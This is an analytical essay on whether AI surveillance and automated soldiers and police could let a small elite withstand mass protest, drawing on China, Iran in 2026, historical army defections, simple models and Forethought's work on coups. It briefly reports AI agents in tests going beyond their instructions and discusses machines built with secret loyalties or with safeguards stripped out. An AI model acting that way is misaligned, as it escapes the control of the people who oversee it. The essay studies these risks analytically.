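Someone who knows her neighbours would join a protest may still stay home because she expects the police to find her afterwards. Surveillance can stop a movement early by making it riskier for everyone to take part, or by leading the police to the few people who would have protested first.

Take a woman for whom prison would be three times as bad as success would be good. Police who film a march can come for her later, but only if the regime survives. If they can identify one marcher in ten, she can expect to lose 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 when the regime survives and gain 1 when it falls. Joining is worthwhile if the chance *P* that it falls satisfies

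*P* > (1 − *P*) × 0.3,

so *P* must be above 0.23. That is her *t*, and under private signals the regime falls at any strength up to 0.77. If facial recognition lets the police identify six marchers in ten, her expected loss is 1.8, *t* is 0.64, and the regime is safe at any strength above 0.36. A regime of strength 0.5 falls in the first case and survives in the second, although the prison sentence hasn't changed. A large crowd also protects its members less than it used to. Police can't arrest 100,000 people on the night of a march, but they can work through the recordings for months.

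In Granovetter's square, the effect of an arrest depends on whom the police choose. If they arrest one of the 100 people at random beforehand, the riot stops growing at the point where that person would have joined, which is at about 50 people on average. If they instead arrest the person with a threshold of zero, no riot starts. Real crowds usually contain several people willing to go first, and others who join a little early, so the police would have to identify and arrest more people.

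Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, use the term anticipatory repression for coercion, intimidation and harassment that come before any opposition has formed. They compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States and a policing platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, the systems had features that make this kind of repression easier, such as police access to data that other government offices had collected. An elite that took over a democracy might therefore inherit much of the equipment for it.

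### What Chinese police gained from facial recognition

The most detailed evidence on whether this equipment works comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) searched nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The study compared these purchases with 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that software compiles from news reports.

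Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area larger than a county) rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose. Buying had increased only slightly before the unrest, so the later increase looks like a response to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most. Beraja and colleagues used weather data to address this problem. On days when unrest occurred elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. One extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of the weather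 by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, but cameras alone made no measurable difference. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks also made no measurable difference, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run places simply buy more technology and have less unrest.

The estimate is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the main calculation it passes only the looser 10% test of statistical significance. About a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Thunderstorms may also affect whether a small local protest goes ahead, but they are unlikely to determine whether a country revolts. The study is therefore decent evidence that facial recognition reduces everyday unrest, but it provides little evidence about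 national uprisings. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

A year after buying AI surveillance technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. Companies that won contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's efforts to prevent protest may help equip other governments.

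### From buying support to making arrests

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who would never lead a protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, considers a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens. This ruler spends money on pensions, clinics and farming, which keeps the mildly dissatisfied from following the committed. If surveillance lets the police find the committed opponents, arresting them is a cheaper way to prevent protest, and the ruler can spend less on everyone else.

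Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that China's police began to build in the early 2000s. It connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police in her home county, who sent officers to stop her. Xu compared counties that had completed the first phase by 2005 with counties that had not. Afterwards, security spending rose about 4% to 12% more in the early counties, and welfare spending grew more slowly there.

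A second phase added street cameras. Counties that piloted them detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, a large increase given that the average was only 0.13. But by 2017 the two groups had similar numbers again. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The data don't show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the cameras had succeeded or had stopped working.

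Xu's argument leaves out a risk of spending less on welfare. People with worse clinics and smaller pensions have more to gain from a new government, which lowers their *t*. An elite that stopped buying support and relied on surveillance instead would need the surveillance to keep working.

Most people put up with being watched, at least in China. In experiments there, Xu (2022) found that digital surveillance deterred people from taking part in politics, and concluded that it could expand quickly without much resistance because it is unobtrusive. But the deterrent may wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people more obedient at first, but they gradually get used to it and reassess the likely consequences of disobeying.

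### Iran in January 2026

A large uprising broke out in Iran even though the government had street cameras, had shut down the internet before, and had years of practice arresting dissidents. Protests over the currency's collapse began around the turn of the year, and by the second week of January crowds in many cities were demanding an end to the regime.

Faraji (2026), in *Witnesses describe gunfire, blocked exits and deadly market fire in Rasht*, collected accounts from the northern Iranian city of Rasht for Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based in Britain. On 7 January people gathered in the market and called on shopkeepers to close. The crowd broke up when the Basij, a paramilitary force, arrived, but gathered again around sunset. The Basij seemed confused at first, because whenever they moved towards one group, another formed elsewhere. On 8 January crowds from several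 districts met in the centre, where one witness saw tens of thousands of people. Security forces used tear gas and live ammunition.

At about 10:30 that night, the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, came in with assault rifles. One witness said they rode two to a motorcycle, one driving and the other shooting. Some people fled into the narrow lanes of the old market, and witnesses said security forces then blocked the exits while parts of the market burned. People inside could stay in the smoke or run towards the guns. On the evening of 9 January, fewer people came out, and the forces fired without warning even at small groups.

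The government also watched people who stayed indoors. *Drones, automation and speed*, Stephen's summary of CNN's reporting, describes a police video called "Identifiable Sounds", which showed drones hovering outside apartment windows to find residents chanting slogans. Officers then put warning stickers on doors and arrested some of the residents.

At the same time, the authorities cut off nearly all internet access almost instantly. Many Iranians had used Starlink, a satellite internet service, to get around earlier restrictions, so the authorities jammed its signals with what experts described as military-grade equipment. The country was largely isolated from the outside world for days. Iran had also shut down the internet during protests in 2019 and 2022, but analysts told CNN that this shutdown was faster and more automated.

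Nobody has established how many people died. In March, the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported two counts of deaths in the crackdown, which it dated to 8 and 9 January. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had counted more than 7,000. Iran International put the number above 36,500, citing classified documents, field reports, medical staff, witnesses and victims' families. The shutdown made both counts harder to check. The Iranian authorities blamed the deaths on rioters they claimed had American and Israeli backing.

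### The pursuit after the protests

A few weeks later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and an Israeli strike killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The bombing was partly meant to make an uprising possible. Mint's *Iran unleashes new crackdown on its people to head off uprising* describes armed men, usually masked and in plain clothes, who patrolled on motorcycles and searched cars at checkpoints. By mid-March the police had arrested at least 500 people, many of them for photographing bombed sites. The Revolutionary Guards threatened any new protesters with a harder blow than the one on 8 January.

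Iranian authorities kept the internet heavily restricted during the war. Financiarul's *Represiune fără precedent în Iran* reports that some government supporters had unlimited access through special "white" SIM cards, while police hunted for people using or selling Starlink terminals.

The arrests continued after the first months of the war. In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) drew on more than 75 interviews to describe Iran's fiercest repression in decades. Security forces had dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed for taking part in the protests, and he next appeared blindfolded in a video confession. In Istanbul, a 23-year-old student named Zahra learned that intelligence officers had threatened to arrest her mother over Zahra's Instagram posts. State media kept showing confessions and announcing executions. Many Iranians told Reuters that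 people who wanted to protest were too frightened to do so.

### What was automated, and what people did

Automation mattered most in the shutdown, which cut off millions of people at once. Jammers and drones also helped, but people operated the drones, stuck the warnings on the doors and made the arrests. In the accounts from Rasht, people also did the shooting, and no witness describes an autonomous weapon. The security forces responded faster than in earlier uprisings. Matthew Levitt, a counterterrorism expert, told CNN that a deployment of this size used to take weeks and now happened almost at once. The government had already used the Basij inside the country during a war with Israel the previous June, so practice may explain the speed better than technology.

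Surveillance didn't stop the January crowds from forming. The crowds shrank after the security forces opened fire. Surveillance may have done more in the following months, when it helped officials find people like Zahra who had posted about the protests. But after thousands of deaths, many people would probably have stayed at home even without cameras, so the quiet streets are weak evidence that surveillance prevents protests.

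China's much more advanced system also depends on people, for example to take home a petitioner whom a camera has recognized at a station. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points to the neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that reach into everyday life in China.

### When repression brings people out

Cutting communications can make a protest larger. Navid Hassanpour argued in 2014 that this happened in Egypt after the government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. People who had been following events from home had to go outside to find out what was happening, and others went to look for relatives they could no longer reach. Protesters appeared in many parts of Cairo rather than mainly in Tahrir Square, and this stretched the police. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

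But activists had already called for a large protest on 28 January, after Friday prayers, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Iran's shutdown did not help the protesters, because its security forces were willing to kill on a large scale. The shutdown also hid what the forces were doing from people in other cities and abroad. A shutdown may help a movement if troops hesitate to attack protesters, but hurt it if they are willing to do so.

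Shutdowns also damage the economy, since shops can't take electronic payments and firms can't reach their customers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt lost at least $90 million in five days. This gives most governments a reason to restore the connection quickly. A government might reduce the damage by keeping chosen people online while everyone else stays cut off, as Iran has done with white SIM cards. An elite whose income came from automated factories and data centres might limit its losses even more easily, if it could keep its own networks running.

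Arrests and blocked websites can also backfire. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes research on online activists imprisoned in Saudi Arabia, who criticized the government less after their release. But when their arrests became public, many more people searched for their names, and their followers became more hostile to the government. When China blocked Instagram during Hong Kong's 2014 protests, some users installed software to get around the block and then came across other forbidden material. Both effects depend on people noticing the repression, so a ruler who can identify individuals and punish them quietly is less likely to provoke a backlash.

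### Frightened people produce bad data

Surveillance systems learn from what people write and do, but people who know they are being watched may hide what they think, a behavior Kuran called preference falsification. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could therefore weaken autocracies by reinforcing rulers' illusions. If citizens only praise the government, software trained on their posts will show that they are content, and the ruler will have no warning when they are not.

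The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument on censorship. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how he scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect political sensitivity. According to his summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people wrote more openly and censors needed it most.

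Yang also found that more data of the same kind would not easily solve the problem, although data from free countries helped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that repression leaves fewer examples of dissent for models to learn from, while users keep inventing puns and euphemisms. It expects posts from X or Facebook to be only a partial solution. Recent language models may be less affected than the model Yang tested because they were trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text.

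False data misleads a ruler more about what people think than about where they are. People can write posts they don't believe, but faking a phone's location or a face at a demonstration is much harder. False data may therefore hide a movement before it appears in public but do little to protect its members afterwards.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that even accurate data leaves the police with a difficult choice. A system that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies action. The police will harass harmless people and create new opponents if the cutoff is too low, but miss real opponents if it is too high. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this dilemma leads governments to tighten control and then abruptly loosen it, as they say China has done.

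Police who use AI to find protest organisers face a trade-off between flagging harmless people and missing organisers. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million would organise a protest, and a system correctly flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, the police get a list of about 100,900 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an organiser. If they raise the cutoff for flagging someone until about 1,000 harmless people remain on the list, they might catch only 300 organisers and miss 700. Better models would reduce both errors, but organisers are so rare that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

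A government doesn't have to arrest everyone its surveillance identifies. In March, Iran's police chief said his force had arrested more than 80 people for online posts and sent warnings to thousands of others. A warning takes seconds to send and may be enough to scare off someone who was only thinking about joining a movement.

False alarms are more dangerous to a ruler when the punishment is severe. Punishment deters people from protesting by making it riskier than staying at home. If the police arrest 60% of protesters and nobody else, protesting adds 60 percentage points to a person's risk of arrest. If they also arrest 40% of the people who stay at home, protesting adds only 20.

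## What changes if machines replace soldiers and police?

A threat of punishment works only while somebody is willing to carry it out, and each machine that replaces a soldier removes somebody who could have refused. In Iran in January 2026, the security forces followed orders to fire on crowds. In other countries, armed men have refused, and governments have fallen within days. Such a refusal is called a loyalty shift, a term that covers soldiers, police or officials who disobey orders or change sides. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) also counts soldiers who stand by.

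### Three decisions by armed men

On 9 October 1989, about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen waited in Leipzig for the Monday march. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting Communist Party chief in the district, phoned Berlin for instructions and got no clear answer. With the crowd already moving through the city, he told the forces to pull back and to use force only in self-defence. His superiors approved this when the march was nearly over. Hackenberg hadn't changed sides, but he was unwilling to start a massacre without an order, and nobody above him wanted to give one.

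In August 1991, senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed them from the parliament building, with tens of thousands of people outside. A few tank crews switched to his side on the first day. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha commando unit to storm the building, but its officers concluded that they would have to kill a great many people, and refused. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

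Soldiers who refuse to shoot protesters may still take power themselves, as happened in Madagascar in October 2025. Chenoweth and Cebul describe how protests over water and electricity cuts began peacefully and became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and technical services, urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, then joined the crowd in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and within days a colonel from the unit was running the country. The same unit had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009.

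Soldiers also watch each other during a coup. On episode 46 of *AXRP*, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. That explains why plotters rush to announce victory on the radio, and why one unit's refusal can spread through an army, much as one rioter's example spread through Granovetter's square.

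### How often armies refuse, and what follows

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which the police failed to contain mostly peaceful mass protests and an authoritarian ruler had no option left but to rely on the army.

| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
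| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 (one case too recent) |

Armies often do shoot, so human soldiers have been an unreliable check on rulers. In the eight cases from 2011 to 2014, only Tunisia's army shifted its loyalty without staging a coup.

Even when the army used force, the ruler fell in 12 of the 19 cases. Croissant and colleagues attribute this mostly to pressure from inside the ruling group. In Poland in 1970, troops and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, but the party leader's colleagues then pushed him out. In Thailand in 1973 and 1992, soldiers attacked protesters, and the king then forced the ruler out. Colleagues and courtiers could still decide that a ruler with an obedient army had become a liability. To escape this check also, an AI-empowered elite would have to do without most of its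 human allies or keep them content.

In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, the link between security force defections and success is strongest among nonviolent campaigns, whose odds of success rather than failure were about 46 times higher when defections occurred. Ignoring partial successes, that increase would raise a campaign's chance of success from 20% to about 92%. The estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, so the true multiple could be quite different. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections, sometimes because civilian officials had stopped cooperating.

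The data don't record whether the defections came before or after a campaign began to win, so Stephan and Chenoweth accept that they can't establish cause and effect. *Disaggregating Defection* describes the evidence on how movements bring about defections as limited and mixed. Its results suggest that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to set off large-scale loyalty shifts, but only of certain types. In an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that numbers matter because they can provoke shifts in loyalty. On that view, a large crowd would lose much of its power if soldiers' loyalty could no longer shift.

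Rulers have long tried to keep their soldiers and police loyal. One method is to divide them into specialised services, such as riot police, palace guards and intelligence troops. Peace Science Digest summarises a finding that moving from minimal to moderate specialisation cuts the likelihood of defection in an average country from 76% to 14% in a given year of an opposition campaign. Dictators also fill the forces with people who depend on them personally. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that such forces are more likely to attack protesters, and that people who expect this are less likely to start a major uprising. Automation would take these methods further, but a ruler with enough loyal soldiers and police may already get much of the benefit.

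### What automation would take away

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government can't do too much harm to its own forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or let someone else do it. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Both restraints weaken as machines replace soldiers and police.

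If machines replace soldiers and police, a resistance movement has fewer people to persuade. A movement facing 10,000 riot police can try to make any of them hesitate, directly or through the many people who know them. If 300 operators and officers could run a machine force of the same strength, the ruler could choose each of them for loyalty, pay them extravagantly and house their families inside his compound. Like Hume's despot, he would still have to win over his guards, but he would need far fewer of them.

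Those who remained would also have less contact with the crowd. Davidson points out that military personnel belong to the society they come from, so a government that ruins the country eventually loses their support too. A conscript on the street may recognize a relative among the protesters, but a remote operator sees them only on a screen, and a fully autonomous machine has no ties to them. People take this into account when deciding whether to protest. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* combines a survey experiment with comparisons across countries, and finds that people expect less repression where the army consists of conscripts, which makes mass nonviolent protest more likely. If people expected to face machines instead, the participation cost *t* would probably rise even before any shots were fired.

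A ruler could also replace a machine force quickly. When a battalion mutinies, the government needs months to train another, and the new one might mutiny too. The government could load new instructions into a thousand robots overnight. Forethought adds that a ruler could later use AI to replace even the people who had supported his coup, so an ally's threat to withdraw support would matter less over time.

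In the regime-change game, all this raises the regime's strength θ. Suppose that a regime stands as long as more than half of its forces obey, and that soldiers refuse in the same proportion as the public acts. If 30% of people are in the street, 30% of soldiers refuse. Half the population then has to act to bring the regime down, so θ is 0.5. Now let machines that never refuse make up a share *m* of the force. When a share *A* of the public acts, only (1 − *m*) × *A* of the force refuses. The regime falls when this reaches one half, so

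θ = 0.5 / (1 − *m*).

With a quarter of the force automated, θ, the share of the population that would have to act, is 0.67. With half automated, θ is 1, so the entire population would have to act. Above half, θ is greater than 1 and no turnout is enough.

The regime becomes safe well before then, because people also have to expect success. Under private signals it falls only if θ is below 1 − *t*. With *t* at 0.3 the limit is 0.7, which θ reaches when machines make up 29% of the force. If nearly three quarters of the population acted, enough of the remaining human soldiers and police would refuse orders that the regime would fall, but too few people would expect that to happen.

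Real soldiers don't mirror the public this closely, and the one-half figure is an assumption. A ruler with hand-picked guards starts with a higher θ, so machines would add less. The example also leaves out what a crowd can do besides win over soldiers, such as stop working. But it does show why a ruler wouldn't need full automation.

### What armed machines can do so far

For decades, some weapons have fired without a human decision. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Weapons that pick out people or vehicles on land are newer, and their use is harder to confirm. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say clearly whether a drone had killed anyone in that mode.

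The war in Ukraine has produced much more evidence about small armed drones. An operator usually flies one through its camera, and a simple model costs around $500. Some can lock on to a target the operator has chosen and fly the last stretch alone, which helps when jamming cuts the link. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, but that small drones still accounted for about two thirds of the Russian equipment destroyed or damaged. Even if 70% of the $500 drones fail, each hit costs only about $1,700 in drones.

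Ukrainian units have also attacked with ground robots. In July 2025 one brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Ukrainian soldiers steered the machines from a distance, so they were out of the line of fire but still made the decisions.

Police robots have done much less. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot to carry an explosive towards a gunman, then detonated it and killed him. In 2023 New York's police tried out a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. The city leased it for about $9 an hour, well below the minimum wage, but it couldn't climb stairs and officers had to accompany it. Because the city still had to pay those officers, the low hourly price didn't mean the robot saved money. The police retired it after a few months. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to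 run and that mass production might bring this below $1, but notes that robots still need major technical progress to match people at every task.

These examples suggest that machines will help a ruler kill people before they help him police them. A drone can fire into a crowd or hover at a window, as Iranian police drones did, but it can't search a flat, take a suspect down the stairs or guard a prison. A government that only wanted to clear a square might need few human police, while one that wanted to collect taxes and keep order in a hostile city would still need thousands.

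Each large military drone also depends on many people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took at least 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. That figure is old, and software can now do some of the watching. Small drones need fewer people each, but Ukraine's still depend on pilots, repair workshops and drivers who deliver batteries and explosives. These people could also refuse orders, although they are further from the crowd and much less visible to it.

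Policy sets some of the limits on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive on them, revised in 2023, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't forbid weapons that select their own targets, and the department can revise it again.

### What the machines need

Suppose that a share *c* of the machines depends on crews, and that these crews refuse at the same rate as the public. When a share *A* of the public acts, the regime loses (1 − *m*) × *A* of its strength through soldiers and another *m* × *c* × *A* through machines that nobody will charge, load or repair. It falls when the total reaches one half, so

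θ = 0.5 / (1 − *m*(1 − *c*)).

When half the force is automated and *c* is 0.5, θ is 0.67 instead of 1. If every machine needed a willing crew, θ would return to 0.5, and automation would give the ruler no advantage.

The value of *c* depends on how long the conflict lasts. During a single night it may be close to zero, because the crews have already loaded the drones. Over several months, batteries wear out, rotors break and the army has to buy parts that may come from abroad. A movement that can keep going for months without giving the machines a crowd to attack has a better chance than one that relies on a single march. But a ruler can select and pay the crews, so they aren't a random sample of the public, and fewer of them would refuse than the formula implies. And *c* falls towards zero if robots build and repair other robots, which is the situation Forethought worries about most.

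Power stations and communication networks are also weak points, but they are hard for a majority to exploit. The same electricity runs hospitals and water pumps. A military force can have its own generators and radio links, and drones that carry their own software can keep flying when the network goes down. Jamming works better against remotely piloted machines than against autonomous ones, so an army that faces jamming has a reason to give its machines more autonomy.

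A rival could also capture the machines. Forethought describes a plotter with far better hacking skills than anyone else, who disables some of the army's systems and seizes the others. If one AI company has helped to design most of these systems, they may share the same flaws, and the discovery of one flaw could expose much of the force to attack. A ruler has to trust the engineers who write and secure the army's software, much as earlier rulers had to trust their guards, and may be unable to check the engineers' work.

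Losing a robot army to a hacker is a real danger for a ruler, but it would help the public little, because the hacker wouldn't need popular support any more than the ruler did. Coups by people are a rough comparison, and four of the six that Croissant and colleagues studied only replaced one dictator with another. A split among the powerful helps the majority mainly when the rivals need allies, and they need allies less when machines replace soldiers and police.

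*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule by threatening people, for example with prison, and by inspiring loyalty. Veitch thinks neither would work on autonomous AI agents. Agents can also move across borders and copy themselves, and foreign hackers can turn them against the state. He adds that replacing workers with AI will leave the regime with more idle and angry citizens.

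Veitch is right that a ruler can't punish a program, but punishment may not be necessary. It is used to control beings whose motives are already fixed, and a developer can retrain a model or switch it off. Veitch's argument therefore depends on AI systems becoming truly autonomous and hard to correct. There are signs that this could happen. In 2026 leading AI companies disclosed several incidents, mostly during tests, in which agents went well beyond their instructions. A general who read those reports might reasonably hesitate to arm such a system. But an AI that disobeys a dictator won't necessarily obey anyone else. Soldiers who refuse to fire usually do so because they care about the people in front of them, whereas a malfunctioning machine might fire against its owner's orders.

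### Could the machines be made to refuse?

One response is to build machines that refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law, including by refusing to take part in coups. Legal scholars such as Cullen O'Keefe have developed a similar proposal called law-following AI. According to Forethought, military AI systems currently just carry out instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Without those operators, the system itself would have to refuse an illegal order, even if a general insisted it was legal.

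If machines could be trained to refuse orders to shoot civilians, they could restrain rulers more firmly than human conscience has. Armies used large-scale violence in nearly half of the cases that Croissant and colleagues studied. A well-trained machine wouldn't shoot because it was frightened or because others were shooting. If every unit ran the same model, they would all refuse together, and none would have to predict what the others would do.

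The same uniformity could also help a ruler. He can't know in advance which of his human soldiers will refuse an order, and that uncertainty restrains him. But he could test a machine in thousands of simulated crackdowns and reword the order until it obeyed. Forethought expects that military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade the machines to help.

Even an honest developer would struggle to say what the machines should do when the law is unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Telling the machines to do nothing in such cases could help plotters, although inaction did save lives in Leipzig. Davidson gives the example of a machine army in which 10% is secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% stands idle whenever authority is in dispute. The 10% can then take the capital unopposed.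 He says it might even be legal under current American law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

A ruler can also change the law. If he packs the courts and issues an emergency decree, a machine built to follow the law may have to enforce it. Veitch quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that law can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". Human soldiers have sometimes refused lawful orders because they thought them wrong. For machines to do the same, developers would have to give weapons their own moral judgement. Few armies would buy such weapons, and many citizens would fear them.

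The hardest objection to answer is that whoever controls the machines' training can train them not to refuse orders. AI companies already have "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few safeguards and which some employees can use. A head of state who controlled the developer could order one for the army. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could strip out many of its proposed protections. It replies that this would take time, that other powerful people might notice and resist, and that many would-be dictators are opportunists who act only when an opportunity arises. This reply is reasonable for a democracy in which courts and legislatures still function, but much weaker for a country whose ruler already controls the developer.

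For this reason Forethought proposes other safeguards as well as refusal. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, so some orders would need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges. Forethought also wants armies to use AI from several independent companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems. The chance that a plotter controls the force is then 10% with one supplier. It falls to at most 2.8% with three independent suppliers of equal size, if a coup needs two of them working for the same plotter. The benefit shrinks if the companies use the same code or answer to the same government.

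A dispute in 2026 tested whether a supplier could hold a government to such limits. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, gave the AI company Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a private company shouldn't dictate what the armed forces may do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which he didn't oppose in principle, and that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI.

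On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings that spring were mixed. Within hours of Trump's order, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

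Forethought had argued a year earlier that contract terms were a promising safeguard because a government can't change them on its own. The department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could buy from another company instead. If only one supplier insists on limits, it bears the full loss of business, while everyone shares the benefit. This is Olson's free-rider problem among companies. Legislation could remove that disadvantage by binding every supplier and the department, as long as the government obeyed it.

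## Whom would biological weapons favour, the few or the many?

Soldiers can refuse orders and robots need suppliers, so some people fear that an elite would turn to disease instead. Rulers have usually had a selfish reason not to kill most of their subjects, because they lived off those subjects' work. An elite whose machines did that work might lose little by killing people. If it could protect itself from a disease, it could tell everyone else to submit or die.

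### What the threat would need

People would have reason to believe an elite's threat to release a disease only if the elite could protect itself and its helpers, control where the disease spread, and bring itself to carry out the threat.

Disease has sometimes harmed mainly one side of a conflict. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that European diseases killed far more indigenous Americans than guns did, including an estimated five to eight million Aztecs who died of smallpox in 1519 and 1520. Many Europeans were immune because they had caught smallpox as children. But an elite would have to create such an advantage deliberately and extend it to its engineers, doctors, guards and their families. If that group numbered 5,000 and the protection worked for 99.9% of them, about five would still be vulnerable, and the chance of it working for everyone would be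 only 0.7%. For a group of 50, that chance would be 95%, so protecting everyone in the group becomes easier as machines replace human helpers.

It is harder to imagine a ruler controlling how a disease spreads. Covid-19 spread around the world within months in 2020 and put both Boris Johnson and Donald Trump in hospital, although they were among the best-protected people alive. A threat also works only if obeying it keeps people safe. If a ruler can't stop a disease once it is released, surrendering then won't protect people, and foreign governments whose citizens fall ill have strong reason to attack him.

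Whether a ruler would carry out a threat to use biological weapons depends on his situation. If people defy him, he must either back down or kill many of the people he wanted to rule. A ruler who needs nobody loses less by killing them, but he also gains little if they can't hurt him. The threat is most believable from someone who is about to lose power anyway and wants revenge or a safe way out.

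To deter people with a biological weapon, a ruler would also have to tell them about it. Koblentz (2003) argued in *Pathogens as Weapons* that the secrecy around biological weapons weakens deterrence. But announcing the programme would give other powerful people a reason to remove him.

Even a believable threat to release a disease might deter fewer people from revolting than one would expect. In the regime-change game, someone joins if *P*, the chance that the regime falls, is greater than *t*, what she loses by joining. If everyone expects the ruler to release the disease when he falls, and it would do each person harm *D*, she can expect *P* × (1 − *D*) − *t* if she joins and −*P* × *D* if she stays at home. The difference is still *P* − *t*, because the disease would reach her either way. The threat changes her decision only if she cares about the harm to others, or leads enough people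 to affect whether the regime falls. It might therefore work best on organisers, who would feel responsible for the deaths.

Armed robots suit a ruler better than disease does. A drone can fire on people who march and spare those who stay at work, which makes marching in particular more dangerous, and it can stop when the crowd goes home. An epidemic can't guard a warehouse or collect taxes, so disease is better suited to blackmail and revenge than to governing. It would appeal mainly to a group that had few armed machines or had lost control of them, since a group with a large robot force could kill more selectively.

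### What two minority governments did

Governments have already used poisons against their opponents at home. In the abstract of a later article, reprinted in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), Koblentz argues that researchers focus too much on foreign enemies when they explain why states acquire chemical and biological weapons. Authoritarian governments may also want these weapons because they fear coups, insurgencies or domestic rivals. His cases are South Africa and Iraq, and he also points to Syria, where Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons against his own people.

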